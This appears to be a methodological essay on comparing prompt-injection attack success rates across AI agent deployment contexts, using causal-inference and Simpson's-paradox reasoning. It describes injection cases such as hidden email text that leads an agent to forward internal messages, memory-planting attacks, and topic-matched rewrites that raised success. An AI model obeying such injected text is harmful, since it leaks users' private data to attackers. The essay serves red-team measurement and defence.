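# Comparing attack success rates across deployment contexts: confounding, unequal sampling and study design

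## What an attack success rate measures and what a comparison claims

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks on a system that succeed. Developers, government institutes and academics measure it through red teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to learn how it fails. Many now report separate rates for different kinds of work an AI system does. Suppose a report gives a rate of 20% for coding agents and 8% for customer-service agents. The difference could mean that coding is a riskier job to give an agent. It could also mean that the red team had better attacks for coding, spent more time on them, or counted success more generously. These explanations call for different responses, but a reader can't tell from the two percentages alone which are correct.

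### Agents, prompt injection and deployment contexts

An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. The model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single input, so an outsider who can write some of that material can try to insert instructions, which is called prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published test report on the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes a simple case. An attacker sends an email with hidden text that asks for the last month of internal messages. When the user later asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages.

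The payload is the text the attacker inserts, and the term covers both the wording and the requested action. The attack goal is the harmful outcome the attacker wants, here a leak of private messages. A red team can pursue one goal with many payloads, and some work far better than others.

Red teams test agents on concrete test cases called scenarios. In the 2025 *Technical Blog* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scenario pairs a legitimate user task with a malicious task hidden in data the agent will read. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. A team may run the same scenario many times because a language model can respond differently to the same input.

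The deployment context is the wider setting in which the agent works: its domain, task, tools, data and instructions. Studies usually reduce it to a task category, a label such as "coding" or "customer service" under which they group their scenarios. A coding agent typically has a command line and reads source files, while a customer-service agent may have an order database and read messages from strangers, so going from one label to the other changes both the tools and the data.

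### What the rate counts

At its plainest the ASR is a fraction. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark for agents, divides the number of successful attacks by the total number of attempts. More generally:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{successes}}{\text{trials}}$$

The denominator is the difficult part, because a trial may be a single attempt, a scenario that the team attacks repeatedly, or an attack goal that the team pursues across several scenarios. Suppose the red team in the example built ten scenarios per context, five for each of two attack goals, and made 20 attempts at each scenario. In coding, all 20 attempts succeeded in two scenarios, one for each goal, and every attempt failed in the other eight. In customer service, two of the 20 attempts succeeded in each of eight scenarios.

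| Unit counted | Coding | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 40 of 200 (20%) | 16 of 200 (8%) |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 2 of 10 (20%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Attack goals achieved at least once | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |

Coding has the higher attack success rate per attempt, customer service has the higher rate per scenario, and the two have equal rates per goal. All of these figures are correct. The attempt rate is the chance that an attacker succeeds with one try at a randomly chosen scenario. The scenario rate describes an attacker who can keep trying, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the number of tries.

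Real reports show gaps of this size. When Fable 5.1 was tested as a coding agent without the safeguards designed specifically against prompt injection, Anthropic reported that 9.26% of attempts succeeded, but that at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Other papers leave the reader to infer the unit. *SoK* (2026) reviews 44 works on the security of multi-agent systems. Thirteen of them compute their own ASR, but they use the term for different units and different conditions for success. The review recommends putting the unit in the name, as in "per-message ASR" or "per-run ASR".

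Denominators also differ in how many trials they include that could not have succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a public competition and divides successes by all the chats that participants held, including those that led to no submitted attack. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a study of web agents, counts each complete run against one scenario as a trial but also labels whether the agent encountered the payload. If the agent did not encounter it and gave no warning, the study calls the run inconclusive. This is sensible because a run in which the agent never opened the poisoned page doesn't show whether it would have resisted the attack.

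### From the rate to the quantity behind it

Most readers want to know something about the agent that would hold beyond the particular attempts reported. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) build their account of red teaming on the distinction between an estimate, which is computed from the data at hand, and its estimand, the quantity the study is meant to measure. They treat the ASR as an estimate and ask what its estimand is. Their worked case is jailbreaking, in which someone prompts a model directly to make it comply with a harmful request, but they think the ideas apply broadly to other red teaming.

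In their framework a "probabilistic threat model" with three components fixes the estimand. The success criteria, written *s*, state exactly which behaviour counts as a successful attack. The goal distribution, $\mathcal{D}$, states which attack goals are of interest and how much weight each one has. The conditions, $\mathcal{C}$, cover what the attacker knows and may do, including the attack method and the resources behind it. For an attacker with a single try, the estimand is then a probability:

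$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,s(L(P);P) = 1\,\right]$$

Here *P* is a harmful request drawn from the goal distribution, *L(P)* is the system's response to it, and *s* equals 1 when that response meets the success criteria. For an agent, *P* is an attack goal delivered through a payload, and *L(P)* is everything the agent does during the run.

A red team uses a finite list of goals in place of the distribution and a judge (a program, a model or a person) in place of the ideal criteria, so it does not observe α itself. Precise measurement also does not fix a bad definition of success. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a study that counts an attack as successful whenever the response contains the word "hibiscus". Such a study could measure its success rate accurately, but that rate would have nothing to do with safety.

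Medical researchers already work under rules of this sort. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate agents' use of tools, points out that the clinical-trial guideline ICH E9(R1) requires researchers to specify five things about any estimand: the population, the treatment, the outcome, how the analysis handles "intercurrent events", and the figure that summarizes the result for the population as a whole. In the coding example, the population would be a stated collection of attack goals and scenarios, the treatment would be the deployment context, and the outcome would be success under written criteria. Intercurrent events happen partway through and change what the outcome means, as when a patient stops taking a drug; for an agent, this could be a run that crashes or never reaches the payload. The summary might be the difference between two per-attempt rates.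 Much published work falls well short of this standard. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the jailbreaking literature and found that definitions of ASR were often ambiguous and that the accompanying code often left out the computation.

### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for a meaningful comparison, which they introduce with a hypothetical clinical trial. Researchers randomly assign patients to a new treatment or to standard care and follow them for three years. In the treatment group 65% survive, compared with 40% under standard care. The difference is indisputable as a description of these patients. To call the treatment superior, however, the researchers must generalise from these patients to a wider population and defend three-year survival as a fair indicator of superiority, when side effects and cost might matter too.

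Now suppose they had compared two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under standard care. A very large trial could make that difference statistically significant, but it would still be no evidence about which treatment works better, because one group was followed for a year longer. The paper calls the missing condition conceptual coherence, which means that the two estimands must be quantities that make sense to compare. It argues that mismatches no competent medical study would contain are common in red teaming, for instance when one rate allows a single attempt per goal and the other allows hundreds.

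Comparisons between contexts are especially prone to this problem because the attack goals tend to change with the context. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss the closest parallel in jailbreaking, where studies compare success rates between risk areas such as adult content and hate speech. These studies don't calibrate the difficulty of their test prompts, so one area may get much harder prompts than the other. The estimands then differ in their goal distributions, and the gap in success rates may come from the prompts alone. Chouldechova and colleagues make an exception for prompt sets that match what users really send to a deployed system. In that case, the two rates describe how often the system misbehaves in each area in ordinary use. The difference between them is meaningful, but it does not show that the system is inherently weaker in one area. Similarly, a red team that sampled its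 attacks from real incidents in coding and customer service could report a meaningful difference between the two contexts even if the attacks were entirely different.

Their other requirement is measurement validity, which means that each rate must accurately reflect its own estimand. In the medical example, a hospital that lost track of deaths in one group would violate this requirement even if the follow-up periods matched. In red teaming, a judge that misses more successful attacks in customer service than in coding would produce a gap in measured success rates between two equally vulnerable agents.

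Using the same procedure in both contexts is neither sufficient for validity nor always necessary. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, which requires one definition of toxicity but separate tests for English and French. An evaluator comparing agents may likewise need one definition of "leaks confidential data" but two tests, since a coding agent might leak data by uploading a repository and a customer-service agent by disclosing someone's order history.

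*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) objects that this diagnosis is qualitative and does not identify where more data would close the gap in evidence. The objection is fair, but for comparisons between contexts the qualitative point has to come first, because extra runs cannot make two different estimands the same.

### Three claims about two contexts

*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), a benchmark of customer-service agents, found attack success rates of about 0.56 in airline support and about 0.28 at a hotel front desk. It concluded that success is "strongly domain-dependent". This can mean that the observed rates differ, that the rates would differ again in new samples, or that the domain causes the difference. Each claim needs different evidence and justifies different decisions.

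Only arithmetic is needed to show that observed rates differ. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, attacks succeeded in 4.82% of chats in tool-use scenarios, 3.13% in computer use and 2.51% in coding. These figures are enough to justify fixing the weaknesses that the red team found and deciding which failures to examine first, but they are a poor guide to anything beyond the tests. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports opposite orderings of coding and computer use, each correct for the attacks used. An automated attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts in coding and 0.07% in computer use. On an external benchmark built from competition attacks, with 15 attempts allowed, the rate was 0.3% in coding and 4.1% in computer use.

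A claim about new samples concerns scenarios and runs that the red team did not try. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 overview of statistical methods for AI evaluation, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the broader universe, because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. The choice of scenarios adds uncertainty to attack success rates in the same way.

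If a difference persists in new samples, it can support forecasts. A company that runs both coding and customer-service agents could use it to decide where to put monitoring staff or an extra approval step without knowing why the rates differ, as long as future attacks resemble the tested ones. The company would also need to know how much harm each success does, which the ASR omits, because a low success rate is no reason to leave a very harmful attack unguarded. For example, NIST found an average success rate of 57% on a 2024 model across five attack goals, which ranged from sending an innocuous email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files and demanding a ransom.

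A single attack success rate doesn't give enough detail to choose a type of safeguard. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) recommends reporting separately how often the agent reaches the payload and how often it then complies. The rate is 20% if every run reaches the payload and one in five complies, but also if one in four runs reaches it and four in five of those comply. In the second case, most attacks already fail because the agent never reaches the payload, and the obvious weakness is how often it complies when it does.

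The causal claim is that the rate would change if someone changed the context but kept the agent, the attacks and the scoring the same. A developer needs to establish this before removing a coding agent's command line to try to make the agent safer, or before retraining a model specifically for one kind of work. In a clinical trial, random assignment makes the two groups of patients alike on average apart from the treatment, so a difference in survival is evidence of a causal effect. An ordinary red-team report compares coding attacks with customer-service attacks without random assignment, so the clinical analogy makes its evidence for a causal claim look stronger than it is.

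The agent itself may also differ between contexts. Fable 5.1 has a safety filter that can hand a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the automated attacker, Anthropic found that the older model had answered 95% of the coding requests that received a valid response, compared with 10% of requests in computer use. No attack succeeded among the 369 coding requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The gap between 9.26% and 0.07% is therefore a difference between two product configurations, and it is weak evidence about how the coding context affects any one model's vulnerability.

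Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, kept the models fixed. Hand-written attacks on two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, succeeded in none of 140 browser runs, while on a coding benchmark the best attack succeeded in all 40 runs against Sonnet 4.6. Saban attributes the gap to safety training that covers browsing better than coding, arguing that "the one thing that moves is the surface", meaning a web page in one case and a file of instructions for a coding agent in the other. But the attackers' goals, the scoring and the attack methods also differed. The browser attacks had goals ranging from halting the task to phishing for credentials, and a program scored them by looking for planted markers and actions. The coding attacks all aimed to steal data, and a language model judged them. Saban tried three attack methods on Sonnet 4.6 in coding,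 with 40 successes in 120 runs overall, so the other two methods never succeeded. Within coding alone, the choice of method therefore changed the success rate from 0% to 100%, a difference as large as the largest gap Saban found between coding and browsing.

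## What must hold for a difference between contexts to be causal

Saban ran different attacks in the browser and in coding, so nobody knows whether the attack that always worked against the coding agent would also have worked in the browser. A causal claim about context is a claim about such missing results. Statisticians express these claims with potential outcomes, the results that the same subject would show under each condition being compared.

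### One attack, two contexts

Take a single attack on a single agent, and suppose a red team could run it both in coding work and in finance work. Let $Y^{\text{code}}$ equal 1 if the attack would succeed in coding and 0 if it would fail, and define $Y^{\text{fin}}$ in the same way for finance. The context affects this attack if the two values differ. Over a stated collection of attacks, the average effect is:

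$$\Delta = \Pr[Y^{\text{code}}=1] - \Pr[Y^{\text{fin}}=1]$$

A red-team report normally gives a different quantity. If $C$ is the context in which the team actually ran an attack and $Y$ is the result, the reported gap is:

$$\Pr[Y=1 \mid C=\text{code}] - \Pr[Y=1 \mid C=\text{fin}]$$

The causal effect compares one collection of attacks with itself in another context. The reported gap compares two collections, each in its own context.

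Medical researchers can rarely observe both potential outcomes for the same patient. Crossover trials give each patient both treatments in turn, but they require the first treatment to have no remaining effect when the second begins. Hernán and Robins (2024) consider this implausible for the treatments covered in their textbook, *Causal Inference*. Red teams are better placed because they can wipe an agent's memory and restore its files between runs, and can compare probabilities of success over many runs.

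An ordinary red-team report does not use this advantage, so a causal reading of its results depends on three conditions that Hernán and Robins set out for observational studies and describe as "often heroic".

### Exchangeability

Exchangeability means that the attacks run in one context would, on average, have done as well in the other context as the attacks actually run there. It usually holds, if at all, only among attacks that are alike in certain measured features $L$, such as the goal, the attacker's experience and the attack budget. In symbols, for each context $c$:

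$$Y^{c} \perp C \mid L$$

Among attacks with the same $L$, knowing where the team ran an attack gives no information about how it would have fared in either context.

Hernán and Robins illustrate the problem with 20 fictional patients, some of whom receive a heart transplant. Seven of the 13 transplant patients die, compared with three of the seven others, so the operation looks harmful. But nine of the 13 were in critical condition beforehand, compared with three of the seven. Among critical patients, two thirds die with or without a transplant, and among the rest a quarter die either way. If the doctors' choices depended on nothing else that affects survival, the transplant had no effect. (An unequal mix can even reverse the order of two overall rates, which is known as Simpson's paradox.)

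A red team violates exchangeability if it gives the coding tests to its most experienced attackers and the finance tests to new staff, because the coding attacks would then have succeeded more often than the finance attacks in either context. An analyst can compare attackers of similar experience if the team recorded it, but there may be other differences that nobody recorded. The analyst can't verify exchangeability from the data, because that would require knowing how the coding attacks would have done in finance, where they weren't run. Random assignment avoids the problem because it balances unmeasured features too, on average.

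### Overlap

Overlap, which epidemiologists call positivity, requires the team to have had some chance of trying each kind of attack in each context:

$$\Pr[C=c \mid L=l] > 0$$

This condition must hold for every context $c$ and every kind of attack $l$ in the population of interest. If doctors gave a transplant to every critical patient, there would be no untreated critical patients to compare them with. The condition applies only to features that matter for exchangeability, so a red team doesn't need attackers in every time zone to try both contexts. An analyst can often check overlap by counting the attacks of each kind in each context.

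Some attacks plant a rule in an agent's long-term memory so that it takes effect in later sessions. If the coding agent has such a memory but the finance agent starts each session afresh, the attack isn't possible in finance, and more runs won't change that. If both agents have long-term memory but the team tried the attack only in coding, the team would need to test it in finance too, because reweighting the existing results can't make up for having no finance results for that attack.

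Even large test sets can easily leave gaps of the second sort. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies prompt injections along nine dimensions with two categories each, such as whether the attack targets the agent's memory and whether it waits for a condition before taking effect. Taking the dimensions two at a time gives 144 combinations of categories, and nine benchmarks together left 19 of them untested.

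### Consistency

Consistency links the potential outcomes to the data. If the team ran an attack in context $c$, the result it saw must be the potential outcome for that context:

$$\text{if } C=c, \text{ then } Y=Y^{c}$$

This requires two things, even though it looks true by definition. The phrase "in finance" must be precise enough for $Y^{\text{fin}}$ to have a definite value, and the data must contain the version of finance that the claim is about.

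The deployment context "finance" combines particular tools, data, instructions, stakes and task lengths. One company's finance agent might pay invoices without approval, while another's only reads statements. An attack that aims to divert a payment could succeed against the first agent but not the second. The effect of "finance" on this attack is undefined until someone specifies which tools, data and instructions would change.

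Random assignment doesn't solve this problem. Hernán and Robins describe two randomized trials of the same operation, with identical protocols and populations, that got different results. The protocol did not specify how to match patients with surgeons. One trial sent its high-risk patients to experienced surgeons, and almost nobody died. The other assigned surgeons without regard to experience, and many high-risk patients died. Likewise, two red teams could randomly assign the same attacks to "finance" and "coding" and get different results because each team built its own finance environment.

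A precise definition of a context can also fail to match the data. An evaluator might specify a finance agent that can transfer money, then find that every finance test in the dataset used a read-only agent. To use those tests, the evaluator would have to argue that the difference doesn't affect the attacks being studied. That is plausible for an attack that leaks account details, but not for one that steals money.

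Some evidence already suggests that the parts of the bundle matter separately. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) tested payloads at different points in an agent's environment and found that placement affected success and that agents on shorter tasks were easier to attack. In 1,440 tests covering 24 reading orders, how early the agent read the payload seemed to make little difference to success. If a study's finance tasks are shorter than its coding tasks, part of the gap in attack success may be due to task length rather than domain.

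A study therefore has to declare what belongs to the context. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about comparisons of models and agent systems. It treats any material difference as an uncontrolled confounder unless the difference is part of the thing compared or of a declared set of variations. The same rule works for contexts. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, a safety filter passed most coding requests to an older model. A customer choosing between two deployed products should count the filter as part of the coding context, but a researcher asking how context affects one model should hold the model fixed.

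Small, explicit changes are the easiest to interpret. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) used pairs of emails that differed in a single clause and tested each under two user prompts, one authorizing only reading and the other authorizing action. A difference in results between the prompts is the effect of a stated change in what the user permitted. Comparing "email" with "finance" would have made it much harder to say what had changed.

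### How precise must the causal question be?

Epidemiologists have argued about a similar problem for years. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, objected to studies that estimate the effect of obesity on mortality because these studies do not specify how a person's body mass index would change. Different ways of changing it might lead to different death rates at the same index. Hernán and Robins give the example of a man who gains 20 kg by exercising less and dies of a heart attack at 49. If he had gained the same weight by eating more, he would not have had a fatal heart attack before 50, so the effect of gaining 20 kg depends on how he gains it.

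Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or is it the Soda?*, replied that the effect of a state differs from the effect of any particular way of producing it, and that scientists need to know both. Pearl defines the effect of obesity through a hypothetical minimal intervention that sets a person's obesity and leaves everything else intact. People can change the pressure in a tyre only through its volume, temperature or amount of gas, yet it still makes sense to ask how pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride. Similarly, a government may be able to restrict cigarette advertising but not smoking itself. Researchers still want to know the effect of smoking on cancer, because it is more stable across societies than the effect of an advertising ban and helps them predict the results of many policies.

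Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, argued that the demand for precision has no natural stopping point. If obesity is too vague, so is exercise, which could mean running or boxing. Running could mean sprinting, and sprinting could mean 100 or 200 metres. They also pointed out that the method sometimes hardly matters. Drugs lower blood pressure through several mechanisms, and patients generally benefit whichever drug they take.

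In their textbook, Hernán and Robins accept that complete precision is impossible. They ask for interventions that are "sufficiently well-defined", meaning that experts see no remaining vagueness that would alter the outcome. An exercise intervention, for example, needn't specify whether people run clockwise round the park. But they object to leaving the intervention unstated. A causal comparison of obese and non-obese people at 40 implicitly assumes an intervention that makes obese people thin overnight, which no treatment can do. It is also hard to tell which confounders matter when the intervention is unstated. If researchers can't specify an intervention, Hernán and Robins recommend using the data for prediction and making no causal claim.

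Pearl's defence works well for features such as "has a payment tool" or "takes 30 steps", which have definite values however an agent came to have them. It helps less with "finance". Pearl concedes that body mass index is only a coarse proxy for obesity, which many factors together would describe better. "Finance" is likewise a coarse proxy for an unlisted set of components, so both sides should want those components listed. They would still disagree about whether "longer tasks" is specific enough or whether the study must say what made the tasks longer. *Where You Inject Matters* gives some reason to ask what made them longer, because it found that agents were easier to attack on shorter tasks, but that the length of the file holding the payload showed only a weak and statistically non-significant trend.

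The endless regress is also less of a problem for red teams than for epidemiologists, because a red team can build several finance environments with different software and data and run the same attacks in each. If the results agree, the broad label is good enough for those attacks. If they don't, the team has found a component that it needs to specify.

### Payloads as confounders and as mediators

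A causal graph represents each factor as a point and each direct influence as an arrow. Here, one arrow runs from context to success, because tools and instructions change how an agent handles an attack, and another runs from payload to success. It is difficult to determine why payloads differ between contexts.

The payloads used in two contexts may differ by accident. Suppose a team already had a large library of coding payloads and wrote its finance payloads in an afternoon. In a causal diagram, arrows then run from the study's design to both the context of each test and the payload used in it. This links context and success through the design and the payload, even if context itself has no effect on success. The payload is a confounder, and comparing results for the same payload in both contexts removes the distortion it causes.

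Payloads may also differ because the contexts do. Someone attacking a bank's agent probably wants to move money, while someone attacking a code repository may want to steal passwords or plant a hidden flaw in the software. In this case, context affects the payload, and the payload affects success. The payload is then a mediator, a step through which context has part of its effect, and holding it fixed removes that part.

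Either process could produce the same table of results, so an analyst has to find out how the team chose its payloads. Often both processes will be involved, for example when a team picks realistic goals for both contexts but writes better payloads for one.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, distinguish confounders from mediators in a related problem, the comparison of language models from usage logs. In their graph, an unobserved feature of the user can affect both the choice of model and the score, which makes it a confounder. For instance, a difficult code repository may influence both which assistant a developer uses and whether its fix works. The model affects the score only through its output, which is a mediator. They show how to calculate a model's value by averaging scores over the outputs the model would produce. The total risk in a context is a similar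 average over payloads, except that the success of each payload must also depend on the context, because context has a direct effect too.

### Two effects worth estimating

Let $r(c,z)$ be the probability that payload type $z$ succeeds in context $c$, and let $\pi_c(z)$ be the share of real attacks in that context that use it. The overall success rate in a context is the sum of each type's share multiplied by its probability of success. Subtracting one context's rate from the other's gives the difference in total risk:

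$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \sum_z \pi_{\text{code}}(z)\,r(\text{code},z) - \sum_z \pi_{\text{fin}}(z)\,r(\text{fin},z)$$

To isolate the context, replace both sets of shares with a single set of weights, $w(z)$:

$$\Delta_{\text{fixed}} = \sum_z w(z)\,\big[r(\text{code},z) - r(\text{fin},z)\big]$$

In the terms used by Chouldechova and colleagues, the fixed-payload effect applies one goal distribution to both contexts, while total risk gives each context its own. Suppose there are only two types of payload, with these invented figures:

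| Payload type | Success in coding | Success in finance | Share of coding attacks | Share of finance attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal data | 20% | 10% | 80% | 30% |
| Alter records | 40% | 30% | 20% | 70% |
| All attacks | 24% | 24% | 100% | 100% |

Either payload is 10 percentage points more likely to succeed in coding, so the fixed-payload effect is 10 points. Yet total risk is the same in both contexts. Adding and subtracting the rate that finance's mix of attacks would have in coding shows why:

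$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \sum_z \pi_{\text{fin}}(z)\big[r(\text{code},z)-r(\text{fin},z)\big] + \sum_z \big[\pi_{\text{code}}(z)-\pi_{\text{fin}}(z)\big]r(\text{code},z)$$

The first sum, the effect of context on a given attack, is +10 points. The second, the effect of the different mix of payloads, is −10 points because coding attackers use the less successful payload more often.

A developer who wants to know whether a model is easier to manipulate when it writes code needs the fixed-payload effect. A company deciding how to divide its monitoring staff across contexts needs the total risk. It also needs to know how many attacks to expect in each context, because both figures are rates per attack. Adjusting for payload would mislead the company by removing a real difference between contexts in the payloads its attackers use.

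Some decisions need both the fixed-payload effect and the total effect. If a developer removes an agent's command line, the fixed-payload effect predicts how the success rate of existing attacks will change. Attackers may then switch to other goals, and only the total effect includes that response.

Each estimand needs an input that red teams often lack. The fixed-payload effect depends on how the payloads are weighted whenever context matters more for some payloads than for others (an interaction). If the coding context raised the success of data theft by 10 points and of altered records by 30, the average effect could be anywhere between 10 and 30 points, so the study would have to state and defend its weights. Estimating total risk requires knowing the mix of payloads that real attackers use, and a red team's own library is poor evidence of that mix.

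Adaptive attackers further complicate the comparison. Jin and Syrgkanis restrict their result to a single round of generation because, in repeated interactions, hidden factors can influence both the mediator and the outcome. An attacker who rewrites a payload after every failure creates a similar problem, since the final payload partly reflects how hard the agent was to attack. Comparing only runs that ended with the same payload would then be misleading. It is safer to hold the attacker's whole strategy fixed, including its budget and rules for revising payloads.

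### What "the same attack" can mean

The fixed-payload effect requires a payload that can move from one context to another unchanged, and many can't. An instruction to make a payment is useless against an agent with no payment tool. Other instructions stop being attacks in the new context. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that asks its reader to send a finished report to a certain address. An agent that sends the report has obeyed an outsider if the user wanted a summary, but it has done what the user asked if the user told it to carry out the document's instructions.

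Only three of their nine dimensions depend mainly on the payload itself. The other six also depend on the user's task or the system, for example whether the system trusts the source and whether the injected request concerns the same topic as the user's. The same payload can therefore become a different kind of attack when the task or system changes.

A study could use the same attack text in every context, which matches an attacker who posts one text on many websites and waits for any agent to read it. A lower success rate in finance might then mean only that the text looks out of place there. The study could instead keep the attacker's goal the same, such as obtaining a confidential record, and use a payload written for each context. This matches an attacker with a specific aim, but the payloads may be better written for some contexts than for others, which would make writing skill a confounder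 again.

The remaining option is to match attacks on how well they fit the task, for instance by comparing only payloads that concern the user's topic and leave the original task intact. The study then measures how well agents resist equally well-disguised attacks, even though the attacks' goals may differ. Matching on fit also takes judgement. Chang and colleagues counted booking a hotel and booking a flight as separate topics, but another team might reasonably have combined them.

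How well an attack fits its context may strongly affect whether it succeeds. Chang and colleagues took 40 cases from the office tasks in AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, and had a language model rewrite them. The new attacks concerned the user's topic, took effect only under a stated condition, and altered the content of the agent's actions without changing which actions it took. Against GPT-5.6-Luna with no added defence, none of the original attacks succeeded, compared with 17.5% of the rewritten ones. The rewriting changed all three properties at once, so the increase can't be attributed to topic alone. The researchers also chose this model partly because it blocked every original attack, so the rewritten set could not do worse. Even so, a study that moved payloads between contexts without checking their fit could easily mistake a difference of this size for an effect of the context.

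## Simpson's paradox and unequal mixes of attacks

For an ordinary red-team report, the team runs whatever attacks it has for each kind of work, without moving payloads between contexts, and publishes one overall success rate per context. If one context got more of the effective attacks, the published rates can put the contexts in the wrong order even when every count is accurate. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which an association between two variables disappears or reverses when an analyst divides the data into groups.

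### A worked reversal

Suppose a red team makes 200 attempts against a coding agent and 200 against a customer-service agent built on the same model. It has two types of payload. Subtle payloads blend into the material the agent is working on, while blunt ones openly order it to do something unrelated. These figures are invented:

| Payload type | Coding | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 108 of 180 (60%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
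| Blunt | 2 of 20 (10%) | 36 of 180 (20%) |
| All attempts | 110 of 200 (55%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |

Overall, attacks on the coding agent succeed 30 percentage points more often than attacks on the customer-service agent. Yet subtle and blunt payloads are each 10 points more likely to succeed in customer service. The overall difference is reversed because 90% of the coding attempts used subtle payloads, which succeed fairly often in both contexts, while 90% of the customer-service attempts used blunt payloads, which rarely succeed in either.

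Each overall rate is a weighted average of the rates for the two payload types. For coding it is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%, and for customer service it is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 20% = 25%. Standardisation applies the same weights to both contexts, as the fixed-payload effect does.

Weighting the two payload types equally, which matches their mix across all 400 attempts, gives a success rate of 35% in coding and 45% in customer service. If payload type is the only relevant difference between the two sets of attacks, these standardised rates estimate what the team would have found by running all 400 attacks in both contexts.

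The 30-point gap, like the gap between coding and finance, is the sum of an effect of context and an effect of the mix of attacks. Weighted by coding's mix, the context effect is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−10) = −10 points. At customer service's success rates, the mix effect is 0.8 × 70 − 0.8 × 20 = +40 points.

An analyst could also weight the difference in success rates by customer service's mix and multiply the difference in mix by coding's success rates. Here the result would again be −10 and +40, because the context makes the same difference to both payload types. If there were an interaction, the two splits could differ, and the analyst would have to report which one they used.

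### Why unequal totals are not to blame

The reversal comes from the unequal mixes of payloads, not the number of attempts, since the team made 200 in each context. Suppose it instead made 2,000 attempts in coding and 20 in customer service, with half subtle and half blunt payloads in each. If the success rate for each payload type stayed the same, the team would expect 700 successes in coding (35%) and nine in customer service (45%), which correctly puts coding lower. When the mixes are equal, the overall difference is a weighted average of the differences for each payload type, so a context with a lower success rate for every type also has a lower rate overall.

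The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives the general theorem that a reversal can occur only if the grouping variable is associated with both the condition being compared and the outcome. In a red-team report, payload types must therefore differ in how often they succeed, and their shares must differ between contexts.

A reader can sometimes rule out a reversal without knowing the share of each attack type, because an overall rate always lies between the lowest and highest rates for the individual types. In the example, coding's overall rate must be between 10% and 60%, and customer service's between 20% and 70%, whatever the mix of payloads. These ranges overlap, so the order depends on the mixes. If even blunt payloads succeeded more than 60% of the time in customer service, no mix could give coding the higher overall rate. Simulations described by the Stanford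 Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggest that reversals occur in less than 3% of randomly generated tables. A red team that picks attacks to suit each context doesn't produce random tables, so this figure is only mildly reassuring.

Equal mixes prevent distortion in differences and ratios of success rates, but they don't fully prevent it in the odds ratio, which many statistical models report. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. With the equal mix, the odds are 0.45/0.55 in customer service and 0.35/0.65 in coding, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.52. The odds ratio is 1.56 for subtle payloads and 2.25 for blunt ones, so the overall ratio is lower than both. A change in the odds ratio after adjusting for payload type therefore doesn't prove that the mix was unequal.

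Unequal totals do affect precision. One more success would raise the success rate by five percentage points for the 20 subtle attempts in customer service, but by only about half a point for the 180 in coding.

They also affect any rate that combines contexts. Across both contexts, 160 of the 400 attempts succeeded, or 40%. If the team had made ten times as many coding attempts at the same success rates, the combined rate would have been 52%, even though the model was no more vulnerable. If a team compares two models by their combined rates but tests one mainly in coding and the other mainly in customer service, the unequal mix can reverse which model appears more vulnerable.

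### Simpson, Berkeley and kidney stones

Edward Simpson described the problem in 1951, although Karl Pearson and colleagues in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903 had noticed similar effects. In his medical example, the association between treatment and recovery vanishes, rather than reverses, when men and women are combined. Half of 40 treated patients recovered, and so did half of 12 untreated patients. But 8 of 13 treated men recovered, compared with 4 of 7 untreated men, and 12 of 27 treated women, compared with 2 of 5 untreated women. The treatment looked useless overall because men were more likely to recover with or without it and most of the treated patients were women.

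The best-known real example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell analysed in 1975. According to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*, the university admitted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. Women had tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex, which made the overall gap look like discrimination. Among applicants to six majors, about half of the men but only 7% of the women had applied to the two with the highest admission rates. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, standardised both sexes to the combined mix of applicants to these majors, and the rates became 39% for men and 43% for women.

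In the Berkeley data, men still had the higher admission rate in two of the six majors, so this is not quite a textbook reversal. The standardised rates also measure something narrower than the raw rates, because they compare men and women who applied to the same majors and leave out whatever led women to apply to the more selective ones.

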